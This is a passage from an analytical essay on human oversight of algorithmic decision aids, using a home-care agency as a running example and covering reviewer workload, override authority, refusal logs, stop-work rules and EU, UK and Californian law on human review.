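Suppose the comparison table shows a home-care reviewer that the decision aid recommends too few hours in her district. To be able to refuse the recommendation, she also needs an alternative figure, enough time to work it out, the authority to enter it, and some assurance that she won't lose her job for doing so. Having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. If the agency triples the time for each file but the payment software accepts only the recommended figure, she still cannot refuse it.

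*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list in its framework for human oversight, which draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It divides the overseer's job into monitoring and intervening. To monitor a system, a person must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention must be feasible given its cost and the effort involved. Under this framework, oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an agency does not meet the standard just by employing a reviewer.

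### Knowledge of the case and of the target

A reviewer should be able to see the original evidence as well as the score. The call workers in Allegheny County could open the county's records, which probably helped them make up for many of the tool's false zeros. In home care, this evidence would include the assessor's notes and the applicant's phone number. To detect a wrong objective, the reviewer also needs to know what the aid predicts and to see the comparison table.

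Telling people more about how a model works can do harm. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even wrong ones, and another in which transparency made people worse at detecting a model's mistakes. Those experiments concern how a model reaches its prediction. The number of hours similar people got in the past is a different sort of information and much easier to use, but whether it helps still needs testing.

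A score can also change what the reviewer looks for. Green describes simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which judges, law students and members of the public unknowingly gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk assessment. A home-care reviewer who has just seen "10 hours" may likewise read the file for signs that ten is about right. The agency could have her read the file first, although answering first gave doctors no measurable protection in the heart-sound trial.

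### An alternative that still works

A reviewer who rejects the aid's recommendation of ten hours of care has to arrive at another number. She needs a manual route, which includes a way to assess the applicant without the aid and a payment system that will accept the result. Manual routes can deteriorate without anybody deciding to close them. The form may still be on the intranet but out of date. Or a manual award may take three weeks to reach the applicant while an automated one takes a day, so a considerate reviewer signs the low award because some care now seems better than more care later. A provisional award would solve that problem by giving the applicant the recommended hours at once, which the agency would raise after the manual assessment.

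Reviewers also need to stay skilled at assessing applicants. Gaube and colleagues describe a dilemma in which people who use AI gradually lose the expertise they need to oversee it, because they practise less and get less feedback. They cite, among other work, an observational study of the risk of deskilling in doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. The most direct remedy is for reviewers to keep deciding some files without the aid. The agency should pick these files at random, since a manager in a hurry would choose the easy ones. The sample should be no larger than necessary, because if the aid is better than the reviewers, the applicants in it will get worse decisions.

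### Authority to override

In the simplest arrangement, the reviewer enters her own figure and it takes effect. Many organisations require more than that. In Allegheny County, for example, call workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" label but not to accept it. Requiring approval only for rejection works like the penalties in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of over-adherence, because it makes disagreement harder whether or not it is justified.

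The extra step may still be worth having. Green lists supervisor approval and written justification among the safeguards researchers should evaluate, and the bail judges' overrides were bad enough that a second opinion might have improved them. A more even-handed version would let every override take effect immediately and have a supervisor check a random sample of overrides and acceptances afterwards, so that both choices carry the same burden.

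Gaube and colleagues work through four examples, including air traffic control, where controllers and their supervisors can ignore an AI recommendation at once and can also disable a malfunctioning system. This gives them a limited power of system-level refusal, which Joan, Omar and Ruth lack.

Authority can also fail when too many people have it. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. An agency can avoid this by naming one person who decides. FedScoop's opinion article on US federal agencies, *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, similarly calls for designated officials with the power to override or suspend a system.

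### Ninety files in a day

Suppose a reviewer has 450 minutes a day to check 90 files, or five minutes for each. If a real check takes 20 minutes, because she has to read the notes, phone the applicant and work out the hours, she can complete only 22 of the 90.

| How she divides the day | Files she really checks | Time for each other file |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time for every file | 0 | 5 minutes |
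| Full checks for as long as possible | 22 | 9 seconds |
| Full checks for some, a quick look at the rest | 15 | 2 minutes |

Checking all 90 files would take 1,800 minutes, which requires four reviewers instead of one. A manager who assigns all 90 to one person has therefore already decided that at least 68 will go through without a real check, whatever the agency's policy on human review.

A caseload limit of 22 would give the reviewer enough time, but unless the agency hires three more people, another 68 applicants join the queue every day. The limit would then reduce the harm from wrong awards by leaving more people with no award. Managers can also undermine the limit with productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, which Gaube and colleagues warn about. A reviewer limited to 22 files still has a reason to skim if there is a bonus for finishing early. Their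 air traffic example is a better model, in which supervisors watch each controller's load and split a busy sector of airspace in two.

If the agency can't hire anyone, the third row of the table is probably the best use of the reviewer's day. Suppose 18 of the 90 recommendations are too low and she picks her 15 full checks at random. She has a better than 97% chance of finding at least one of the low recommendations, and on average she will find three. The other 15 low recommendations may well go through. Although this is a poor way to correct bad awards, it is likely to reveal that the aid produces them, provided somebody collects her findings. These 15 files can also be the ones she decides without the aid, which would keep her in practice.

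### The right to stop work

An employer can protect reviewers by judging them on whether their decisions were sound and never on how often they agreed with the aid. NaviHealth's reported targets did the opposite. Reviewers also need a way to report faults to someone outside their line of management without being punished. Industrial safety has a well-developed form of this protection called stop-work authority.

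US federal regulations for offshore oil and gas operations, published online in the eCFR, require operators to give all personnel the authority to stop work or decline a task when there is an imminent danger. A danger qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure it stops in an orderly way.

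Restarting work is more restricted than stopping it, because only the person with "ultimate work authority" over the facility may decide that the danger is over or never existed. The operator has to designate this person in advance, make sure everyone knows who it is, and put each decision to restart in writing.

Under the rules, workers must be able to stop work "without fear of reprisal". Operators must train new staff in the procedure for stopping work, review it at every safety meeting, and post a notice explaining how to report unsafe conditions. If the regulator finds that a company's safety programme does not comply, it can impose civil penalties or begin proceedings to disqualify the company as an operator.

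Formal authority seems to explain only a small part of when people stop work. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) found that decisions to stop were common, but were about how to do the work rather than preventing accidents. Written procedures rarely led to a stop. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) concludes that stopping depends on more than a worker's willingness, and that the authority to stop needs a workplace that supports it.

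Practitioners told the trade magazine Safety+Health that in unsupportive workplaces, some workers feared punishment or ostracism, while others knew that if their department slowed down, another would have to speed up. *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017), a student thesis, also reports that these schemes operate differently in practice from what organisations advocate, but it is based on only six interviews.

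This evidence covers when people stop, but not how many injuries the authority to stop prevents. It suggests that an office should treat refusal as an ordinary part of the job. A reviewer who can mark a file "needs another look" several times a day will probably use that option more readily than an emergency power she has to invoke against her manager. The evidence also suggests that a rule against reprisals can restrain a manager but not the colleagues who have to take over the unfinished files.

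### Where the comparison with offices fails

On an oil platform, the worker can often see or smell the danger. But the harm from an award that is 20 hours short builds up over months in somebody else's home, and most of it would not count as imminent danger under the offshore definition. An office that copied that definition would protect Omar when a paralysed man has nobody to turn him in bed, but not when a hundred people go without a bath.

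Stopping work usually makes everyone safer on a drilling rig, but in a benefits office it leaves applicants with nothing. The office can therefore safely suspend a decision aid only if it has a manual route or a provisional award to fall back on. A driller who stops the job also stops the dangerous activity, but when a reviewer refuses one file, the decision aid keeps producing recommendations for everyone else.

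The restart rule is also difficult to transfer. The person with ultimate authority on a platform can look at the valve to see whether it is fixed. In an agency, that person may be the manager who bought the system and has promised savings from it. The agency should give the decision to restart to someone else, or at least make the manager answer to an outside body.

The offshore rules require somebody with power over the whole operation to explain in writing why it may continue. This requirement would work well in an office. Most offices have no such duty, so a reviewer can override the same kind of recommendation every day for a year without anyone having to explain why the aid still makes it.

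### What a record of refusals can reveal

A log of refusals could create that duty. For each file, it would contain the recommendation, the reviewer's decision and a short reason. The reviewer should give a reason for accepting as well as for rejecting, because some reviewers accept a recommendation after checking it and others accept it because they had no time to check. If most acceptances were made without checking, the agency would know that it doesn't have human review in practice.

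A single refusal is weak evidence against an aid because any reviewer can be wrong, but a cluster of refusals is stronger evidence. Suppose an agency has ten districts and its reviewers handle 1,000 files in each. In nine districts, they raise the recommended hours in 4% of files and lower them in 3%. In the tenth, they raise them in 22% and lower them in 1%. Ordinary prediction errors should run in both directions, so 220 increases against ten reductions suggest a systematic problem in that district.

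The log can't show the cause. The aid may have the wrong objective, the district's data may be faulty, or its reviewers may be unusually generous. To find out, the agency could send assessors to visit a random sample of applicants in the district, including some whose recommendations the reviewers accepted. If those applicants also need more care than they received, the reviewers' generosity is not the explanation. If the district's records are also correct, and the aid accurately predicts the hours that people used to get, the remaining explanation is that the aid has the wrong objective.

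Reviewers' prejudices can also produce clusters of overrides. Green recommends tracking overrides to check for racial disparities. In Kentucky, such a log would have shown that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. An agency that treated every cluster as a fault in the system would have changed the system instead of addressing the judges' bias.

The agency needs the random full checks even when the log is empty and reviewers seem content, because the doctors using the hospital algorithm and most participants in the heart-sound trial did not notice what was wrong.

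Somebody then has to act on the pattern. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight.

- **Real-time:** someone corrects individual outputs, as when a radiologist changes an AI-generated report.
- **Systemic:** someone looks at many cases together and can retrain or redesign the system.
- **Compliance:** someone enforces legal and contractual duties.

A reviewer who finds a problem she cannot fix passes it to the next layer. In the air traffic example, developers analyse which recommendations the controllers accepted and rejected, and experienced controllers look for errors that recur across sectors. In the radiology example, a clinical lead can suspend the AI for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor.

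The framework is a template for documenting who does what. Its creators tried it on four kinds of work and found that it brought out dependencies and risks they might have missed, but they did not measure whether it reduces harm. It may also fail to draw attention to a wrong objective. In their hiring example, software scores applicants from recorded interviews, and the overseers monitor transcription errors, sound quality, accents and differences between groups. These checks are sensible, but none compares the scores with how well the people hired later do their jobs.

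The person who receives the log needs the power to change the target and a deadline for acting. For example, they might have 30 days to change the target, suspend use of the aid in the affected cases, or explain in writing why its use should continue. Otherwise, complaints can accumulate for years, as they did over Robodebt, the Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments.

### Advice only where it helps

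Records of how people respond to advice can also help designers decide when to give it. In selective recommendation, a system advises only where its advice is likely to improve the decision. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 studies. People assisted by an algorithm did better than both unassisted people and the algorithm alone in only 16 of them. McLaughlin and Spiess attribute this to designers usually optimising recommendations as if people would follow them automatically.

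In their model, a person would make decision A if the system stayed silent. The system can recommend R or say nothing. Her final decision D is

D = R if there is a recommendation and she complies with it, and D = A otherwise

This assumes that a recommendation never leads her to do the opposite. Advice can then change an outcome only if she complies and R differs from A. Making the software more accurate does not improve outcomes in cases that she would have got right anyway or where she would have ignored it.

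McLaughlin and Spiess tested this with 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Each person decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. The player knew which job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type. All of the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who used only the job, or only the personality type, could get at most 76% of decisions right.

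| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best prediction for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best prediction, but silent for some personality types | 78.8% |
| Best prediction for non-engineers, but silent for some personality types | 80.1% |
| Best prediction for non-engineers, never silent | 81.6% |

The standard algorithm did no better with a human than it could have done alone. The two designs that sometimes withheld advice did better, but a design that always gave advice scored highest. Its lead over the next design, which sometimes withheld advice, could easily be chance. Choosing which cases to optimise for seems to have mattered at least as much as withholding advice.

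The top design also gave some bad advice on purpose. It recommended rejecting everyone with personality type E, because most of the sales and communications applicants of that type were bad. The engineers of that type were good, and the designers relied on players to notice this and override the recommendation, which players often did. The same design could have been disastrous at NaviHealth, because it works only if people can easily refuse the advice.

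When an automated aid gives no recommendation on a file, the office reviewer has to assess that file in full, which takes her 20 minutes. If this happens with 15 of her 90 files, she has just enough time to assess them and spend two minutes on each of the others. If it happens with 30, the full assessments alone would take 600 minutes, which is more time than she has, so she will have to guess.

None of this helps if the objective is wrong. The experimenters knew which applicants were good, so they could tell good decisions from bad ones. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that designers with less information should train recommendations on people's past mistakes. If the home-care agency counted every departure from past hours as a mistake, the aid would learn to make recommendations just when a reviewer was about to award somebody enough care. Some of the research McLaughlin and Spiess cite tries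 to increase workers' compliance with advice by using records of when they departed from it. An agency could use its refusal log in the same way, and would then lose evidence that its target was wrong.

### Green's case for approval before adoption

All these arrangements assume that the agency should be using the aid. Green thinks policymakers too often skip the question of whether it should, because they trust human reviewers to catch whatever goes wrong. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that people must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

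Many of the 41 policies share a legal source or a subject, so these figures do not represent 41 independent judgments. Eleven of the 20 restrictions are the European Union's data protection law, its counterpart for the police, and national laws that implement them. Ten of the 14 documents about discretion concern risk assessment in American criminal justice and the Allegheny County tool. Green's main point does not depend on the count. He found no policy that required an agency to test, before adopting a system, whether people could oversee it.

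Green's first objection is that the policies lack supporting evidence. An agency can escape a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. People with real discretion often choose the wrong recommendations to override. The policies that demand "meaningful" review don't define it, and he argues that its usual components either fail to improve decisions or are extremely hard to achieve. He may be too pessimistic about discretion, since the Allegheny workers coped well with faulty scores, though he acknowledges that result as an exception. But an agency can't assume its own staff will do as well.

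His second objection is that promising human review makes bad systems easier to adopt and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better investigators might have prevented that arrest, but it is hard to see why a police force would want a system if its investigators have to reject 24 of every 25 matches.

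Some regulators suggest that if people agree with a system too often, its decisions should count as fully automated. Green replies that an agency should improve or stop using a system that needs frequent overrides. This seems right. A quota of overrides would be even worse than the regulators' suggestion, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

Green proposes that for high-stakes decisions, the agency should have to justify the system before using it, in two stages.

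In the first, the agency writes a report. He would rule out some uses altogether, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency considers how much judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgment and the algorithm is reliable, software can do most of the work, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In the mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. To find out, the developer would first run quick laboratory tests with members of the public and then test the people who would use the system at work. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor these users afterwards.

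In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology and must first describe its purpose and effects in a public report. For state and federal agencies, he suggests using the existing American procedure for new regulations, in which the agency invites comments and must respond to them.

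A wrong objective ought to come to light in the first stage. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy only if it predicts something the agency can measure with reasonable accuracy and validity, and he warns specifically about bad proxies. The home-care agency would have to defend past hours as a measure of need in front of people who remember the shortage of carers. Public criticism changed the target of Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, but it might not have changed the hospital algorithm's target, because a city council would probably have accepted health spending as a reasonable measure of illness.

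### Delay, and the errors of unaided officials

An obvious objection to Green's proposal is that it is slow, and officials keep making mistakes while they wait for a better tool. Green limits the process to high-stakes decisions and notes that the first laboratory tests can be quick, but he doesn't estimate how long approval would take.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on how long a bad system would otherwise stay in use. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and its officials get 1,000 wrong. A sound aid would reduce that to 800, and an aid with a wrong objective would increase it to 1,500. Approval takes six months. If the aid is sound, the delay leads to 6 × 200 = 1,200 avoidable errors. If the objective is wrong and nobody would notice for three years, rejecting the aid prevents 36 × 500 = 18,000 errors.

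Now suppose the review catches half of all wrong objectives and approves every sound aid. If p is the chance that the objective is wrong, the review reduces errors overall when

9,000p > 1,200(1 − p), or p > 12%

If the agency had a good refusal log and would notice the fault within six months, rejecting a bad aid would prevent only 3,000 errors. The condition becomes

1,500p > 1,200(1 − p), or p > 44%

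These figures are invented, but they suggest that logs and the power to suspend a system can partly replace a long review. A log can't replace the review where reviewers have no way of noticing the fault, as at the hospital, or where the first mistakes can't be repaired. The calculation also treats all errors as equal, though an aid that concentrates its errors on one district may be worse than officials who spread the same number across ten.

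In practice, an agency seldom knows that its officials get 1,000 decisions wrong, because nobody has counted. This is a weakness in Green's proposal, which would leave the mixed cases to unaided people until someone shows that an algorithm improves on them, although they have never had to pass a test themselves. That default would have favoured the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied, despite their poor record.

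The agency's report should therefore hold the officials to the same standard as the aid. Before adopting the aid, the home-care agency could have a panel visit 200 recent applicants and compare the hours they need with the hours reviewers awarded and the hours the aid would have recommended. If the aid does worse than the reviewers, the agency should reject it. If the reviewers also awarded many applicants too few hours, rejecting the aid is not enough. Green points out that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform the way it works, and this agency could start by giving each reviewer fewer than 90 files.

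## What does the law require of human review?

Several laws now require some of the working conditions that make refusal possible, but none of those compared here limits how many files an employer can give a reviewer in a day. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates AI systems much like products, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, and the Platform Work Directive covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which manage workers through apps. The United Kingdom and California have their own tests of whether a human took a real part in a decision.

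Most of these rules are meant to protect the person a decision affects. They treat the reviewer as that person's safeguard, so a law can require human review and still give the reviewer very little.

| Rules | Information | Competence | Authority | Time | Protection from reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's capacities and limitations | "Necessary" competence and training | Power to disregard, override or reverse an output | Only "necessary support" | None |
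| GDPR, Article 22 | None specified | None specified | Implied by the right to human intervention | None | None |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | None specified | Necessary competence and training | Power to override | "Sufficient human resources" | Against dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
| UK data protection law | None specified | None specified | Implied by "meaningful" involvement | None | None |
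| California's privacy regulations | The output and other relevant information | Ability to interpret and use the output | Power to change the decision | None | None |

### Overriding an output under the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help public authorities decide who gets benefits. The home-care agency's decision aid would be high-risk if the agency were in the EU. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

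Under Article 14, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets people oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists what those people must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
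- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

An aid that restored its own figure after Ruth changed it would therefore break the rules. If the aid accepted her figure but the agency's separate payment software rejected it, the agency would be at fault, but Article 14 places no duties on it.

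The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The July amendments did not change this wording, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms.

Omar could argue that a reviewer whose manager will dismiss him for overriding a recommendation has no authority to override it. That seems right, but neither article mentions dismissal, so a regulator or court would have to agree. He could also argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file. The agency would probably reply that Article 26(3) preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

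Beyond single cases, a deployer must also suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the market regulator if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A refusal log could supply that reason, since an agency with a cluster of 220 increases in one district would find it hard to claim that it had no warning. But Article 26 leaves the decision to suspend to the agency, not to Omar. The only logs that Article 26 requires are those the system generates automatically, which need not include anyone's reasons.

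The Act specifies a number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, so a wrongful arrest like the one in Detroit could still happen after a single check.

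None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including recruitment, credit and public benefits. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note of 3 December, gives the same dates, so they had not changed again by then.

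Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the dates do not depend on when the technical standards are ready. It adds that older systems come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. An employer that buys a ranking tool in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore keep using it without ever having to comply with Article 26. Older systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply, and the original Act set their deadline at August 2030.

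### What awareness of automation bias can require

Article 14 of the AI Act appears to be the first provision of EU law that names a cognitive bias. It requires providers to keep people "aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that a warning in the manual is not enough, because the article requires oversight to be effective, and a provider who never checks whether the warning works cannot know that oversight is effective.

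Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that the duty falls on the right organisation. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload and training, which the deployer controls. They propose reading Articles 14 and 26 together, so that a deployer must help its reviewers with automation bias wherever it controls the causes. If that includes measures that reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, a manager who assigns 90 files to one person could be in breach. They call a duty on deployers plausible, and it would make the law much more useful. But a deployer would object that Article 14 places the duty on providers.

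Suppose the duty exists and an applicant complains that Joan signed her award without thinking. One wrong award proves little, since Joan might have read the file carefully and agreed with the aid. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that courts would have to rely on experts to examine the conditions of the work, including the time stamps on decisions. This could work against the worst employers, because records of 68 approvals at nine seconds each would make a psychological test of the reviewer unnecessary.

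A court would also need some idea of what the right decision was, and the provider, employer and judge may each apply a different standard. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of a hiring system treats the results as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men. The women's rate is only 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't simply adopt the provider's percentage.

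The problem is worse when the objective is wrong. If the agency defines a correct award as the hours that similar people received before, all of Joan's approvals count as correct, and an expert who accepts that definition will find no automation bias.

Article 14 mentions only the tendency to accept too many recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that the legislators would rather tolerate people rejecting good recommendations than following bad ones. They warn that providers might respond by designing systems that encourage too many overrides. The mid-Atlantic bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied overrode too many recommendations even without such encouragement. A law that took this finding into account would have to address both accepting bad recommendations and rejecting good ones.

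They suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. This is sensible, although the research does not yet offer a dependable remedy. The EU gave the delay in those standards as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

### When producing a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

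Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation can easily avoid it by hiring somebody to sign them, as Green describes. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, examines the assumption that such a signature is enough oversight, as well as the assumption that human operators have the authority to decide.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The court held that SCHUFA's calculation was itself an automated decision if the bank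 "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to lend.

The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the agency that produced the score would not have had to explain it to the applicant, and the bank would have been unable to. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of the judgment, the test is whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person who made the final decision had real power to decide otherwise. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court asked who had real authority and found that the agency did.

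The judgment does not fix how strong the influence has to be. Suppose two banks each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. At one, a loan officer reads every file and usually finds that the applicant could not afford the repayments. At the other, the officer looks only at the score. A court that relied on the refusal rate would treat both banks alike, although only the second leaves the decision to the score. The court would need evidence of what each officer read and how long they took to tell the banks apart.

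The ruling also concerned two separate organisations, whereas the home-care agency uses its aid in-house, so a court might just ask whether Omar's signature is enough to stop the award from being solely automated. DLA Piper, a law firm, notes that the board of European data protection regulators expects a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Omar hardly meets that standard, since he would lose his job for changing one. If a regulator agreed, the applicant would gain a right to proper human intervention. This wouldn't help Omar directly, but it would give the agency a reason to stop threatening him.

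An organisation cannot assume that complying with the AI Act will satisfy the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider and deployer could fulfil Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still produce an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the court looks at the whole decision-making process.

The European Commission's draft guidance on which systems are high-risk takes a similar approach. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the guidance considers a system's actual influence on employment decisions, so a hiring tool may still be high-risk even if a human formally has the last word. This would help with a gap that Laux and Ruschemeier criticise. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems that only support a human assessment, and it lets providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. The gap is smaller than their account suggests, though,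 because the exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people, and most systems that score individual applicants do.

Article 22 seems to stand as the EU adopted it in 2016, and DLA Piper's 2026 note still describes it in that form. The omnibus of July 2026 amended the AI Act. In November 2025, the Commission separately proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under that proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

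### Protection for reviewers in platform work

The Platform Work Directive is the only one of these laws that protects the reviewer from the employer. Article 10(2) (official text on EUR-Lex) requires a platform to provide enough staff to oversee how automated decisions affect its workers. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, "including for overriding automated decisions". The directive also protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing it. If Omar reviewed decisions about couriers for a delivery company, in a country that had implemented the directive, his manager could not lawfully threaten to dismiss him for overriding one.

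The protection in Article 10(2) may not cover everyone who approves decisions, because it applies only to staff whom the platform has charged with oversight and evaluation. Article 10(5) requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and any equally harmful decision, but does not require that person to have any particular training. The law could therefore protect a team that studies decisions afterwards but not the manager who approves them. National legislators could close this gap by giving both the same protection.

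Proving a reprisal may also be harder for a reviewer than for a courier. If a courier shows facts suggesting that the platform dismissed her for using her rights under the directive, Article 23 generally requires the platform to prove that it had another reason. That rule covers people who perform platform work. An office reviewer normally does not, so she would have to rely on whatever rules of evidence national employment law provides.

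Article 10 requires the platform to evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, together with workers' representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, including changing the system or ending its use "if appropriate". Under Article 11, workers can demand an explanation and a review of a decision, and the platform must answer the request for review within two weeks. Regulators can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

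Most of this is not yet in effect, because a directive generally binds private companies only once national law implements it. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that every other member state missed it. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the same reporting, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia.

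About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Such laws may help couriers without protecting the people who review an algorithm's decisions, so a count of countries overstates how many have put Article 10 into national law.

A slightly earlier count in Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) lists only three countries, omitting Lithuania, and eight that had not published a draft. Germany was among the eight. On 25 September, its upper house had asked the government for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The Commission can take late governments to court, and Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for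 its delay over the whistleblower directive. Some governments may still be waiting to see whether the EU weakens the platform rules, as employers' groups have asked.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. "Meaningful" should exclude a reviewer who spends two seconds on each decision and approves them all. The Act does not specify what the reviewer must know or how much time she needs, although ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

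The same Act made it easier for organisations to rely on solely automated decisions. They can now make most significant decisions this way if they inform the person affected and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive information such as health data. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the changes had "decimated" people's protections, Computer Weekly reports. She is right that people lost a general restriction and kept mainly a right to complain afterwards, but "decimated" is too strong because the safeguards remain in place.

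The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September 2026 and called for an AI bill to protect human rights. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the government made no commitments by its deadline to respond. For now, a British reviewer has to rely on the word "meaningful" and on ordinary employment law.

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision. She must analyse the output together with any other relevant information, so a reviewer who sees only a score does not meet the requirement, however long she studies it. She must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis.

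However, the special rules on automated decisions do not apply to a business whose reviewers meet this definition. Those rules require a business to notify people, explain its use of the technology and, in many cases, let them opt out. The exemption gives a business as much reason to describe its reviewers as competent as to employ competent ones. The regulations apply only to businesses, so a public home-care agency would not have to follow them.

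In 2026 California's legislature passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. The California State Senate records votes of 53 to 14 in the Assembly and 28 to 10 in the Senate. The bill then went to Governor Newsom to sign or veto.

A human must review and corroborate a decision if the employer relies primarily on an automated system to make it, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, an article on the California State Senate website. The worker could also learn that the employer had used AI and ask to see the data behind the decision. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes the same duties of review, notice and access.

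A duty to corroborate could be more useful than a duty to review, but it can protect against a wrong objective only if corroboration requires separate evidence. Suppose a similar rule required a head teacher in Houston to corroborate a teacher's low score from the district's software. She could watch several lessons and might reach a different conclusion. If she only checked that the software had added up the test results correctly, she would confirm the score without learning whether the teacher was any good.

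### What these laws leave out about the objective

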